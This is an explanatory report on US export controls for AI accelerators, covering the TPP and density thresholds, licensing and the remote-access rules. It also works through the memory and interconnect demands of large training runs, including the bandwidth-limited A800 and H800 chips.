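# What US export controls on AI chips cover: processors, memory and interconnect in large-scale training

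## The parts of a training cluster and how US export controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to export the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and Macau. In October 2023 it announced that it would extend the requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial goods with military uses, writes and enforces the rules. In its October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can help a military design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

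Training a large model means running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers after each batch. A single processor would take far too long, so companies join thousands of them into a cluster that trains one model. The cluster needs computing speed, memory that can keep the processors supplied with data, and fast links between them. US export controls are based on only some of these properties.

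### From the logic die to the cluster

The basic unit of a cluster is the accelerator, a processor package built for AI calculation. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the best-known example. The logic die at the centre of the package, a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp, does the calculating. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which breaks down into multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the dedicated units that Nvidia introduced for this in 2017. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third, which makes 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

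Nvidia and its competitor AMD design their logic dies, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia has reached this limit, so from its Blackwell generation of 2024 onwards, it joins two dies with a very fast connection to make them act as one processor.

A logic die has room for only a little memory, so the model's data sit beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips (the ordinary working memory of computers) with an unusually wide connection to the die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that move between a processor and its own memory, has improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing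 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre processors doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

TSMC mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of fine wiring to form a package, which is what most people mean by "a chip". Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor also package and test chips. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then mount the package on a circuit board that supplies it with power and connects it to other components. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Quanta build servers, which hold several accelerators (typically eight for the H100) in one chassis with general-purpose processors, storage and cooling.

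Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network uses very fast links within a group of accelerators, which let them exchange intermediate results almost as if they shared a memory. Nvidia makes these links, called NVLink, and the switch chips that route traffic over them. In an H100 system the group is usually the eight accelerators in one server, and in some later Nvidia systems it is the 72 accelerators in a whole rack.

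The scale-out network joins these groups into a cluster over slower connections. It uses either InfiniBand, which Nvidia dominates, or Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres. Each server has a network card that sends and receives data, made by companies such as Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Switches direct traffic between servers, and their makers include Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light for the fibre between switches, then back into electrical signals at the other end. Large transceiver suppliers include Coherent in the United States and InnoLight and Eoptolink in China.

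### Control-list entries and the two measures of a processor

BIS sorts sensitive goods into entries on the Commerce Control List, each with a code. The entry for advanced chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods (software and technology have the letters D and E). Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 cover processors, and paragraph c covers HBM sold separately. Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain 3A090 chips. A server with encryption functions might belong under a different code, so BIS added a paragraph z to several other entries to cover goods that reach the same performance.

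Two numbers decide whether a processor falls under 3A090. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on a datasheet in TOPS or teraflops. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A processor can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the formula multiplies by bit length to cancel that advantage. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800.

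The H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 989 teraflops, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that two of every four values in a matrix are zero and that the processor can skip them. BIS counts only the lower, dense figure. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP, though for the H100 the 8-bit and 16-bit results are practically the same.

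The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. In practice, this means dies made with processes of about 16 nanometres or below. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported in November 2023 that, according to a Commerce Department official, the small memories on the die itself count towards the area but separate HBM stacks do not. Nvidia lists the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is about 19.4, more than three times the highest density threshold in the 2023 text.

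BIS needs the density measure because buyers could easily get around a limit on speed alone by using more chips that are each slower than the limit. Lowering the limit would catch those chips, but also discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards that, in CSET's reading, the government did not want to control. Density distinguishes a small modern chip from a large old one of the same speed. BIS also considers whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres, and treats gaming cards more lightly. The density measure also has a weakness, because a designer can lower a chip's density by spreading the same calculation over more silicon, although this makes the chip more expensive.

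According to CSET, companies calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board, so a manufacturer can't lower it by dividing the processing among several slower chips on one board. A bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished package that contains it, because manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging.

Neither TPP nor performance density takes account of memory or interconnect. Doubling the H100's memory bandwidth or removing its NVLink connections would change neither figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defined "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined bandwidth between a chip and its memory, and "interconnect bandwidth" as the transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, adding both directions and excluding links to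 other chips in the same package. Applicants for certain licences must report both figures. Only the memory figure has a ceiling, which determines how officials review the application, not whether the chip needs a licence.

### Licences, destinations and review

An entry on the control list means that an exporter must check whether a given destination requires a licence, not that exports are banned. The same check applies to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between parties within a foreign country. Some transactions qualify for an exception. For instance, CSET explained that under the 2023 rules a seller could send a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 to China after notifying BIS at least 25 days ahead, which was simpler than applying for a licence.

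BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries of concern for national security and missile technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, under the rules in force since 19 November 2026 advanced chips need a licence for all three groups and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, five countries where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with US headquarters can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

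The review policy guides how officials decide a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, they start from the position that they should refuse, and they will refuse most applications. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh the particular transaction without a presumption either way. Some destinations have a presumption of approval. Using the H100 as an example, CSET expected in 2023 that BIS would probably refuse a licence for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba and probably grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

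In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, and of chips with comparable or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence, and applicants must certify, among other things, that US customers will not wait longer for their orders and that an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips before they leave. Shipments of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 additional applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

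### Chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea

An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan or a memory stack made in South Korea could reach a Chinese buyer without entering the United States. US law covers both through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The version for advanced chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, applies only to products that meet all of its several conditions.

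To fall under the rule, a product must either be the direct result of specified technology or software under US jurisdiction, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is the result of US technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use design software and machines from US companies such as Synopsys, Applied Materials and Lam Research, so nearly all advanced chips meet this condition. The product must also appear in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related z paragraphs. Paragraph c of 3A090 lists HBM, so the rule covers Korean memory stacks as well as Taiwanese processors.

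The last condition is the destination. The November 2024 text named the country groups, along with companies anywhere that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the scope is now worldwide. The rule brings a Taiwanese accelerator under US jurisdiction, but not every sale needs US government permission. The seller must then work through the same questions about classification, destination, buyer and use as an exporter in California.

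### Controlling the item, the user or the use

A sale can require a licence because of the item, the recipient, or what the recipient does with it. The same H100 can need a licence under one of these tests but not under another.

If a university in Shanghai orders an H100, the seller needs a licence because of the chip's TPP and because China is in Country Group D:5. The university's identity may affect whether the licence is granted, but not whether the seller must apply for one. This kind of control, control of the item, is the easiest to check because the relevant numbers are on a datasheet and a laboratory can measure them. It also gives companies a reason to design products that stay below the rule's threshold while keeping as much as possible of the capability the rule does not measure.

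The best-known control on users is the Entity List, a public register of companies, institutes and other organisations. Sellers need a licence to supply them with goods under US jurisdiction, often including goods that no performance threshold covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 names in December 2024, all with a role in developing or producing advanced chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. For some listed companies, including Huawei, BIS applies a broader foreign direct product rule. Production must still involve US technology, but the product no longer has to appear in 3A090. A foreign factory may therefore need a licence to make even an ordinary chip for Huawei. The rule also covers unfinished wafers.

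The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls users it does not name. A German-owned company in Germany, which is in none of the restricted country groups, can buy an H100 without a licence, but a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent cannot. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that sellers need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS originally placed this requirement among its "end-use" controls, even though it depends on where a company is headquartered, so the legal label is a poor guide to what a provision tests.

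User controls depend on what the seller knows. In export law, a company "has knowledge" of a violation even if it knows only that one is likely to occur later. CSET points out that the law also attributes what one employee knows to the whole firm. A seller that notices a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, has to investigate before it ships. A buyer can still get around these controls by hiding the real owner behind an intermediary.

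A control on use depends on how goods are used, regardless of their technical class or owner. Older examples cover nuclear, missile and military uses. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added one for data centres that supply large amounts of computing over a network to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold is a combined 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A Norwegian firm with a data centre in Norway can buy H100s without a licence as long as it serves European customers. If it later rents out more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs authorisation for chips it already owns and has not moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

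The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so the rule can treat two Chinese customers differently even if they rent identical accelerators in the same building. A chip's datasheet doesn't show what a customer will use it for, so the exporter has to rely on the data centre's own checks of its customers. BIS treats it as a red flag if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about them.

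## What one large training run asks of memory and interconnect

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only how fast an accelerator calculates. If its memory or links can't deliver data fast enough during training, the processor waits, whatever its TPP.

How long it waits depends on the model and on how engineers divide the work. For example, a language model might have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 80 layers. Its hidden size might be 8,192, meaning that 8,192 numbers represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it passes from one layer to the next.

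Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the layers in order and the model predicts each next token. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how the prediction error would change if the parameter changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

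### Memory capacity: 16 bytes for every parameter

Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. Most large runs combine Adam with mixed precision, in which the accelerators multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers but update a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. In *ZeRO*, a 2019 paper from Microsoft, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues added up the memory this takes. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each of the two averages, for a total of 16 bytes.

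For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1.12 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the model needs at least 14 of them before it has processed any text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar size for a 70-billion-parameter model from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. A full checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, took about 1.2 TB, or 132 GB without the optimizer's data.

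The forward pass also produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. For a model built like OpenAI's GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the number of activations at about 12 × hidden size × tokens × layers. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, the example model would produce 64 billion activations, which take up 129 GB at 16 bits. To save memory, engineers often use recomputation, in which the accelerators store only the input to each layer, 10.7 GB in all, and repeat the layer's forward calculation when the backward pass reaches it. The forward pass accounts for a third of the calculation in a step, so repeating it increases the total by about a third.

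The simplest way to use many accelerators is to give each a full copy of the model and different text to process. However, an H100 cannot hold the 1,120 GB that the example model needs, and the copies would all store the same numbers. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed sharding, in which each accelerator stores only part of this data. The first stage of their method divides the optimizer's data among the accelerators, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights. With 64 accelerators, the three stages reduce the memory needed on each to 293, 155 and 17.5 GB, respectively.

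Only the third stage gets below 80 GB on its own. In that stage, an accelerator has to fetch each layer's weights from the others shortly before using them, and it deletes them afterwards. Sharding makes up for a shortage of memory with traffic between accelerators, so a cluster of chips with little memory depends more on its links.

Newer accelerators have several times the H100's memory, but large training runs can still exceed it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for the later stages of training, describes a run in which one copy of a model occupied 32 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Because there was no second copy across which to split the optimizer's data, each accelerator's share came to about 279 GB. This was more than its memory could hold, so the software streamed the data from a local disk.

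### Memory bandwidth: operations per byte

Whether memory is fast enough depends on how much calculation the accelerator gets out of each byte it reads. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations in a calculation divided by the number of bytes that move between memory and the logic die. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a processor can reach:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

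The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 TB per second, and its 16-bit peak is 989 teraflops, so the chip can perform 295 operations for each byte its memory delivers. A calculation that needs fewer operations per byte leaves part of the processor idle, and faster memory would speed it up. Above 295 operations per byte, only a faster processor would help. The growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's best data-centre chips imply that this threshold has doubled about every two and a half years.

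Large matrix products in training are well above it. Multiplying the activations of 8,192 tokens by a weight matrix of 8,192 rows and columns takes 1.1 trillion operations. If each number moves only once, the accelerator reads two matrices and writes a third, about 403 megabytes (MB) in total, so the intensity is about 2,730 operations per byte. It is this high because each weight is read once and used for 8,192 tokens. If eight accelerators divide the weight matrix between them, each does an eighth of the operations but still reads all the activations, so the intensity falls to about 820.

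The Swiss supercomputing centre saw the effect when training the first Apertus model, as Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. The model was trained on Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a processor of the H100's generation with a general-purpose one. Power limited the modules, and memory used a large part of that power by default. The engineers turned on a setting that slows the memory and speeds up the processor within the same power budget, and the run processed more tokens per second.

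Some parts of a training step have low intensity. Adam's update reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter but does only a few operations on them, so memory bandwidth sets its speed. However, the update happens only once per step, and sharding splits the work across GPUs. Over 64 H100s, the example model's update would take about 9 milliseconds.

Generating text is different because a model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For a single user, the accelerators read every 2-byte weight for each token and do one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte, which keeps an H100 at about 0.3% of its peak computing speed. Eight H100s together need 5.2 milliseconds to read the example model's 140 GB of weights, so they can't produce more than about 190 tokens per second for that user, however fast their logic dies are.

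Operators improve on this by generating text for many users at once, so that each weight read serves all of them. If weights were the only data to read, roughly 300 simultaneous sequences would keep an H100 busy. But the model also stores results for the earlier tokens of each sequence, known as keys and values, and reads them again for every new token. If it stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer and token, a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes up 2.7 GB, which is read for that sequence alone. Eight H100s have about 500 GB left after the weights, enough for about 185 such sequences. Even with all of these running, the chips would do fewer than 50 operations per byte read.

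Reading the prompt, the first stage of answering a user, is closer to training because the model processes many tokens together. Short sequences also leave room for larger batches. But for long answers, memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

Reinforcement learning adds text generation to training. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. *Miles v0.1* describes a run in which 32 of 64 accelerators only generated text, with up to 128 attempts in progress at a time, each up to 65,536 tokens long. This split does not show how long the accelerators waited for memory, because attempts at tasks of this kind also pause while other software responds.

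The accelerators that generate text must receive the new weights as training proceeds. Xu and colleagues found this transfer to be one of the two main bottlenecks when they scaled up reinforcement learning for Apertus 1.5. As laboratories do more of their training on generated text, total processing performance (TPP) alone becomes a worse guide to how useful an accelerator is.

### Four ways to divide the work

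Engineers divide training among accelerators in four main ways and usually combine several. These methods differ greatly in how much data the accelerators exchange and how long they can wait for it.

Most of the exchanges are collective operations, in which every accelerator in a group takes part. In an all-reduce, the group adds up corresponding numbers from all its members and gives each member the total. The first half, a reduce-scatter, leaves each member with a different part of the total, and the second, an all-gather, sends every part to all members. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard amount of traffic for a group of N accelerators. Each accelerator sends (N − 1)/N times the size of the data in each half, or 2(N − 1)/N times in the whole all-reduce. For large groups, this is nearly twice the size of the data and barely grows with N.

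In the table, S is the number of tokens that a group processes at once (a microbatch), h is the hidden size, and b is the number of bytes per value.

| Division | What an accelerator sends | How often | Volume each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 2(N − 1)/N × its gradients in bytes |
| Data parallelism, fully sharded | Weights and gradients | Every microbatch | 3(N − 1)/N × the weights in bytes |
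| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of a layer | Four times per layer and microbatch | 2(N − 1)/N × S × h × b |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | Once each way per microbatch | S × h × b |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Four times per expert layer and microbatch | At most k × its own tokens × h × b, for k experts per token |

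In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text, and an all-reduce combines their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. A copy may occupy several accelerators. Coles and colleagues used batches of 16.8 million tokens, enough for 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. With eight accelerators per copy, 4,096 accelerators would hold 512 copies of the example model, and each copy would process four sequences per step. Each accelerator would hold an eighth of its copy's gradients, 17.5 GB, and send about 35 GB per step in the all-reduce.

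Eight H100s have too little memory for the full 1.12 TB, but the first stage of ZeRO spreads the optimizer's data over all 512 copies and leaves about 35 GB of weights and gradients on each accelerator. This adds no traffic, because each accelerator updates its part of the weights between the two halves of the all-reduce, and the second half then distributes the new weights instead of gradients. The second stage adds no traffic either. The third stage raises traffic by half, because the accelerators have to gather the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

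Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across a group of accelerators, which process the same tokens at the same time. In the standard version, from the Megatron-LM software that Nvidia introduced in 2019, each accelerator computes part of the layer's output, and the group combines the parts with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a block of consecutive layers. The groups pass on only the activations at the block boundaries, 134 MB per sequence in the example, and gradients of the same size on the way back. Each transfer takes under 3 milliseconds even at 50 GB/s one-way. But accelerators sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With p stages and m microbatches, the basic scheme leaves them idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time, or 16% for 4 stages and 16 microbatches.

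Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many separate blocks of weights (experts) and each token passes through only a small number of them, k. Different accelerators hold different experts, so each token travels to the accelerators that hold its experts and the results travel back. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a paper from Nvidia, point out that an accelerator's traffic is at most k times its own tokens, however large the group. In tensor parallelism, traffic grows with the group if each accelerator's share of the tokens stays the same. Expert groups can therefore be much larger than tensor groups, and Fan and colleagues place each one on 64 of the 72 accelerators in a rack that shares a scale-up network.

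### Eight accelerators and one sequence

The speed of the scale-up network matters most for tensor parallelism. Suppose eight H100s split every layer of the example model and train on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The activations they have to combine are 8,192 × 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 134 MB. In an all-reduce among eight accelerators, each sends 1.75 times that amount, or 235 MB. With four all-reduces in each of 80 layers, each accelerator sends 75 GB in total.

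The calculation takes about six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four more operations because it needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradients of the activations and one for those of the weights. For 70 billion parameters and 8,192 tokens, this gives 3.4 quadrillion operations. The estimate leaves out comparisons between tokens within the sequence, which would add somewhat less than a tenth. If each accelerator sustains 400 teraflops, about 40% of its peak, the eight accelerators together need 1.08 seconds.

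| Link speed, one-way | Time to send 75 GB | Total if nothing overlaps | Total if everything overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | 0.17 s | 1.24 s | 1.08 s |
| 200 GB/s | 0.38 s | 1.45 s | 1.08 s |
| 50 GB/s | 1.50 s | 2.58 s | 1.50 s |

The fastest link in the table is the H100's NVLink, which Nvidia advertises as 900 GB/s because it adds both directions. The middle one is the NVLink of the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, on which DeepSeek trained V3. The slowest is a 400-gigabit-per-second network card, a common choice for the scale-out network.

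Cutting bandwidth from 450 to 200 GB/s makes the sequence take at most 17% longer, but cutting it to 50 GB/s more than doubles the time. In an early experiment, Rajbhandari and colleagues spread the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, and each accelerator reached about 5 teraflops, less than 5% of its peak. For this reason, engineers usually keep a tensor group within one scale-up network. The Apertus team used groups of four because their servers held four accelerators.

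The right-hand column assumes that the accelerators send data while they calculate. If the two activities overlap completely, the step takes only as long as the slower one, and the 200 GB/s link adds no time. This is difficult in tensor parallelism because the all-reduce can't start until the accelerators have multiplied the matrices, and the next operation needs its result. Fan and colleagues explain that engineers can split a matrix product into smaller ones and send the first results while calculating the rest, but smaller products have a lower arithmetic intensity. Real runs fall between the two columns.

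With full recomputation, which repeats two all-reduces per layer, each accelerator would send 113 GB and the calculation would take 1.43 seconds. Faster processors make the links more important. If each accelerator sustained 1,060 teraflops and the activations stayed at 16 bits, the original calculation would take 0.41 seconds, hardly longer than sending the data at 200 GB/s.

Fully sharded data parallelism moves much more data but can hide it better. An accelerator knows in advance which weights it will need, so it can fetch them while it works on earlier layers. For 16-bit weights and a large group, the formula in Fan and colleagues' paper simplifies to:

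time to calculate ÷ time to fetch weights = tokens per accelerator × link speed ÷ calculating speed.

With 8,192 tokens, 50 GB/s one-way and 400 teraflops, the ratio of calculation time to transfer time is 1.02. For each sequence, an accelerator calculates for 8.6 seconds and sends 420 GB, which takes 8.4 seconds. The link is just fast enough here, though it would severely slow tensor parallelism. If calculation and transfer overlapped completely, eight accelerators could finish eight sequences in about 8.6 seconds, compared with 20.6 seconds for tensor parallelism without overlap over the same links.

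The drawback is a larger batch, because every accelerator needs its own sequence. With 4,096 accelerators, one step would process 33.6 million tokens, twice as many as in the Apertus run. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that very large batches can slow learning. Pipeline parallelism can reduce the number of model copies, and therefore the batch size, but each copy needs several microbatches to avoid idle time.

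Engineers can therefore partly compensate for slow scale-up links by dividing the model differently. Fan and colleagues derive the tensor group that minimizes communication time when all weights and activations are sharded:

group size = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (Bt/Bc)).

Here h′ is the number of values per token in the middle of a layer, s the number of tokens per accelerator, Bt the bandwidth within the tensor group and Bc the bandwidth between groups. If h′ is four times the hidden size, s is 8,192 and Bc is 50 GB/s one-way, the best tensor group size is about 6.6 when Bt is 450 GB/s and 4.4 when Bt is 200 GB/s. The formula ignores overlap, and in practice engineers choose a size that divides the model evenly. It still indicates that they would use smaller tensor groups and more sharding if links inside the group were slower.

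### What large clusters achieve

Utilization, the usual measure of success, is the share of an accelerator's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs, excluding recomputation. Xu and colleagues reached 20 to 33% in the main phases of training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 on 2,048 accelerators. They measured this against the nominal peak of 989 teraflops, which the modules could not reach under their power limit. Start-up, checkpoints and stalls before failures reduced the effective rate by roughly another 30%. The 400 teraflops in the example is therefore optimistic for that system.

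For the first Apertus model, Coles and colleagues used up to 4,096 accelerators. They kept the batch size fixed as they added hardware, and at the largest scale each accelerator was still about 80% as efficient as in a small cluster. The team calls the main obstacle the "communication wall". Part of it came from delays that a datasheet's bandwidth figure doesn't reflect. The accelerators exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay, and throughput improved when the team combined them into fewer large ones. Congestion also held up the short control messages that precede a transfer, until the engineers changed the network software.

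Commercial clusters are larger. Fan and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 accelerators, which averaged about 1,060 teraflops each, more than the H100's 16-bit peak. Speed per accelerator was only 2% lower with 12,288 accelerators than with 4,096. Unlike in the Swiss test, the batch grew with the cluster, which makes high efficiency easier to maintain. Nvidia was also testing its own software on its own hardware. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Meta developed for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators and tested with its Llama 4 model.

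Generating text requires hardly any bandwidth outside the group of accelerators running the model. A token is only a few bytes, so 128 accelerators producing 100,000 tokens per second send out less than half a megabyte per second. If the same 128 were training the example model together with other groups, they would send about 280 GB per step. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to check whether a country is secretly training large models. Accelerators could keep their fast links within a small group, while the connection to the outside would be fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. They warn that advances in distributed training make such checks harder, and methods that synchronize the copies of a model only occasionally would reduce the traffic the limit is meant to block.

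## The A800 and H800: a limit on bandwidth between chips

The first US rule on AI chips, from October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip could both calculate fast and exchange data fast with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which calculated as fast as the original A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS dropped the condition on link speed a year later. By then Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had bought H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, and its engineers later described how they had coped with the slower links.

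### Two conditions in the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090, which covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", counted over all its inputs and outputs, had to be at least 600 GB/s, and it had to score 4,800 or more on an early form of total processing performance (TPP). A chip with a transfer rate below 600 GB/s was therefore outside the entry, however fast it computed.

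"Aggregate" means exporters had to add up the transfer rates of all of a chip's connections. For an Nvidia accelerator, these are mainly NVLink and PCI Express, the standard connection to the rest of the server. "Bidirectional" means they counted both directions, so 600 GB/s is 300 GB/s in each direction. The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach this rate, so a software limit that the buyer could undo did not exempt a chip.

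Only traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories" counted. High-bandwidth memory is DRAM, which is volatile (it loses its contents without power), so traffic between a logic die and its high-bandwidth memory did not count. For both conditions, exporters used the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told companies a few days after the rule came out that it covered only very fast chips that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". She presented the rule as a narrow control on the most advanced chips of the day that would disrupt ordinary trade as little as possible. She did not explain why the bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip before the H100, had exactly 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth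 and scored 4,992 on the computing measure, so BIS probably set both thresholds just low enough to cover it.

Regulators probably added the link condition because a fast chip with slow links is still useful for work that fits on a few chips, but wastes much of its speed when thousands of chips train one model. The condition also kept gaming cards out of the entry. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores above 4,800, but it has no NVLink and connects to other chips only through PCI Express.

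### How Nvidia changed its chips

Nvidia introduced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. Bandwidth in the table is the sum of both directions, as in the rule.

| Chip | Computing score (threshold 4,800) | NVLink | NVLink and PCI Express (threshold 600 GB/s) | Within 3A090 in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 464 GB/s | No |
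| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 528 GB/s | No |

On these chips, NVLink consists of separate connections of 50 GB/s each. The A100 has twelve, the H100 has eighteen, and the Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, have eight each.

Nvidia could also have avoided the rule by reducing the chips' computing speed. For the A100, a 4% reduction would have been enough, but Nvidia instead cut its NVLink bandwidth by a third to make the A800. The H100 would have needed a 70% reduction in computing speed, so cutting its NVLink bandwidth by 56% left a much better chip for training models.

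The A800 and H800 remained on the control list, in a lower category that the Bureau of Industry and Security had added for chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s of link bandwidth. Chips in this category needed a licence for export to a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but not to China.

The H800 also has slower 64-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, attributes both this and the reduced NVLink bandwidth to regulatory compliance. The slower arithmetic may be due to a separate part of the October 2022 rule, which restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. Kendler described these as machines with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64 bits in a specified volume. An H100 reaches up to 67 teraflops at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them could form such a machine.

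The slower 64-bit arithmetic matters for scientific simulation, but language models train on 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers, so it hardly affected DeepSeek. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia had made 64-bit units a lower priority in its data-centre chips in any case.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it needs about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

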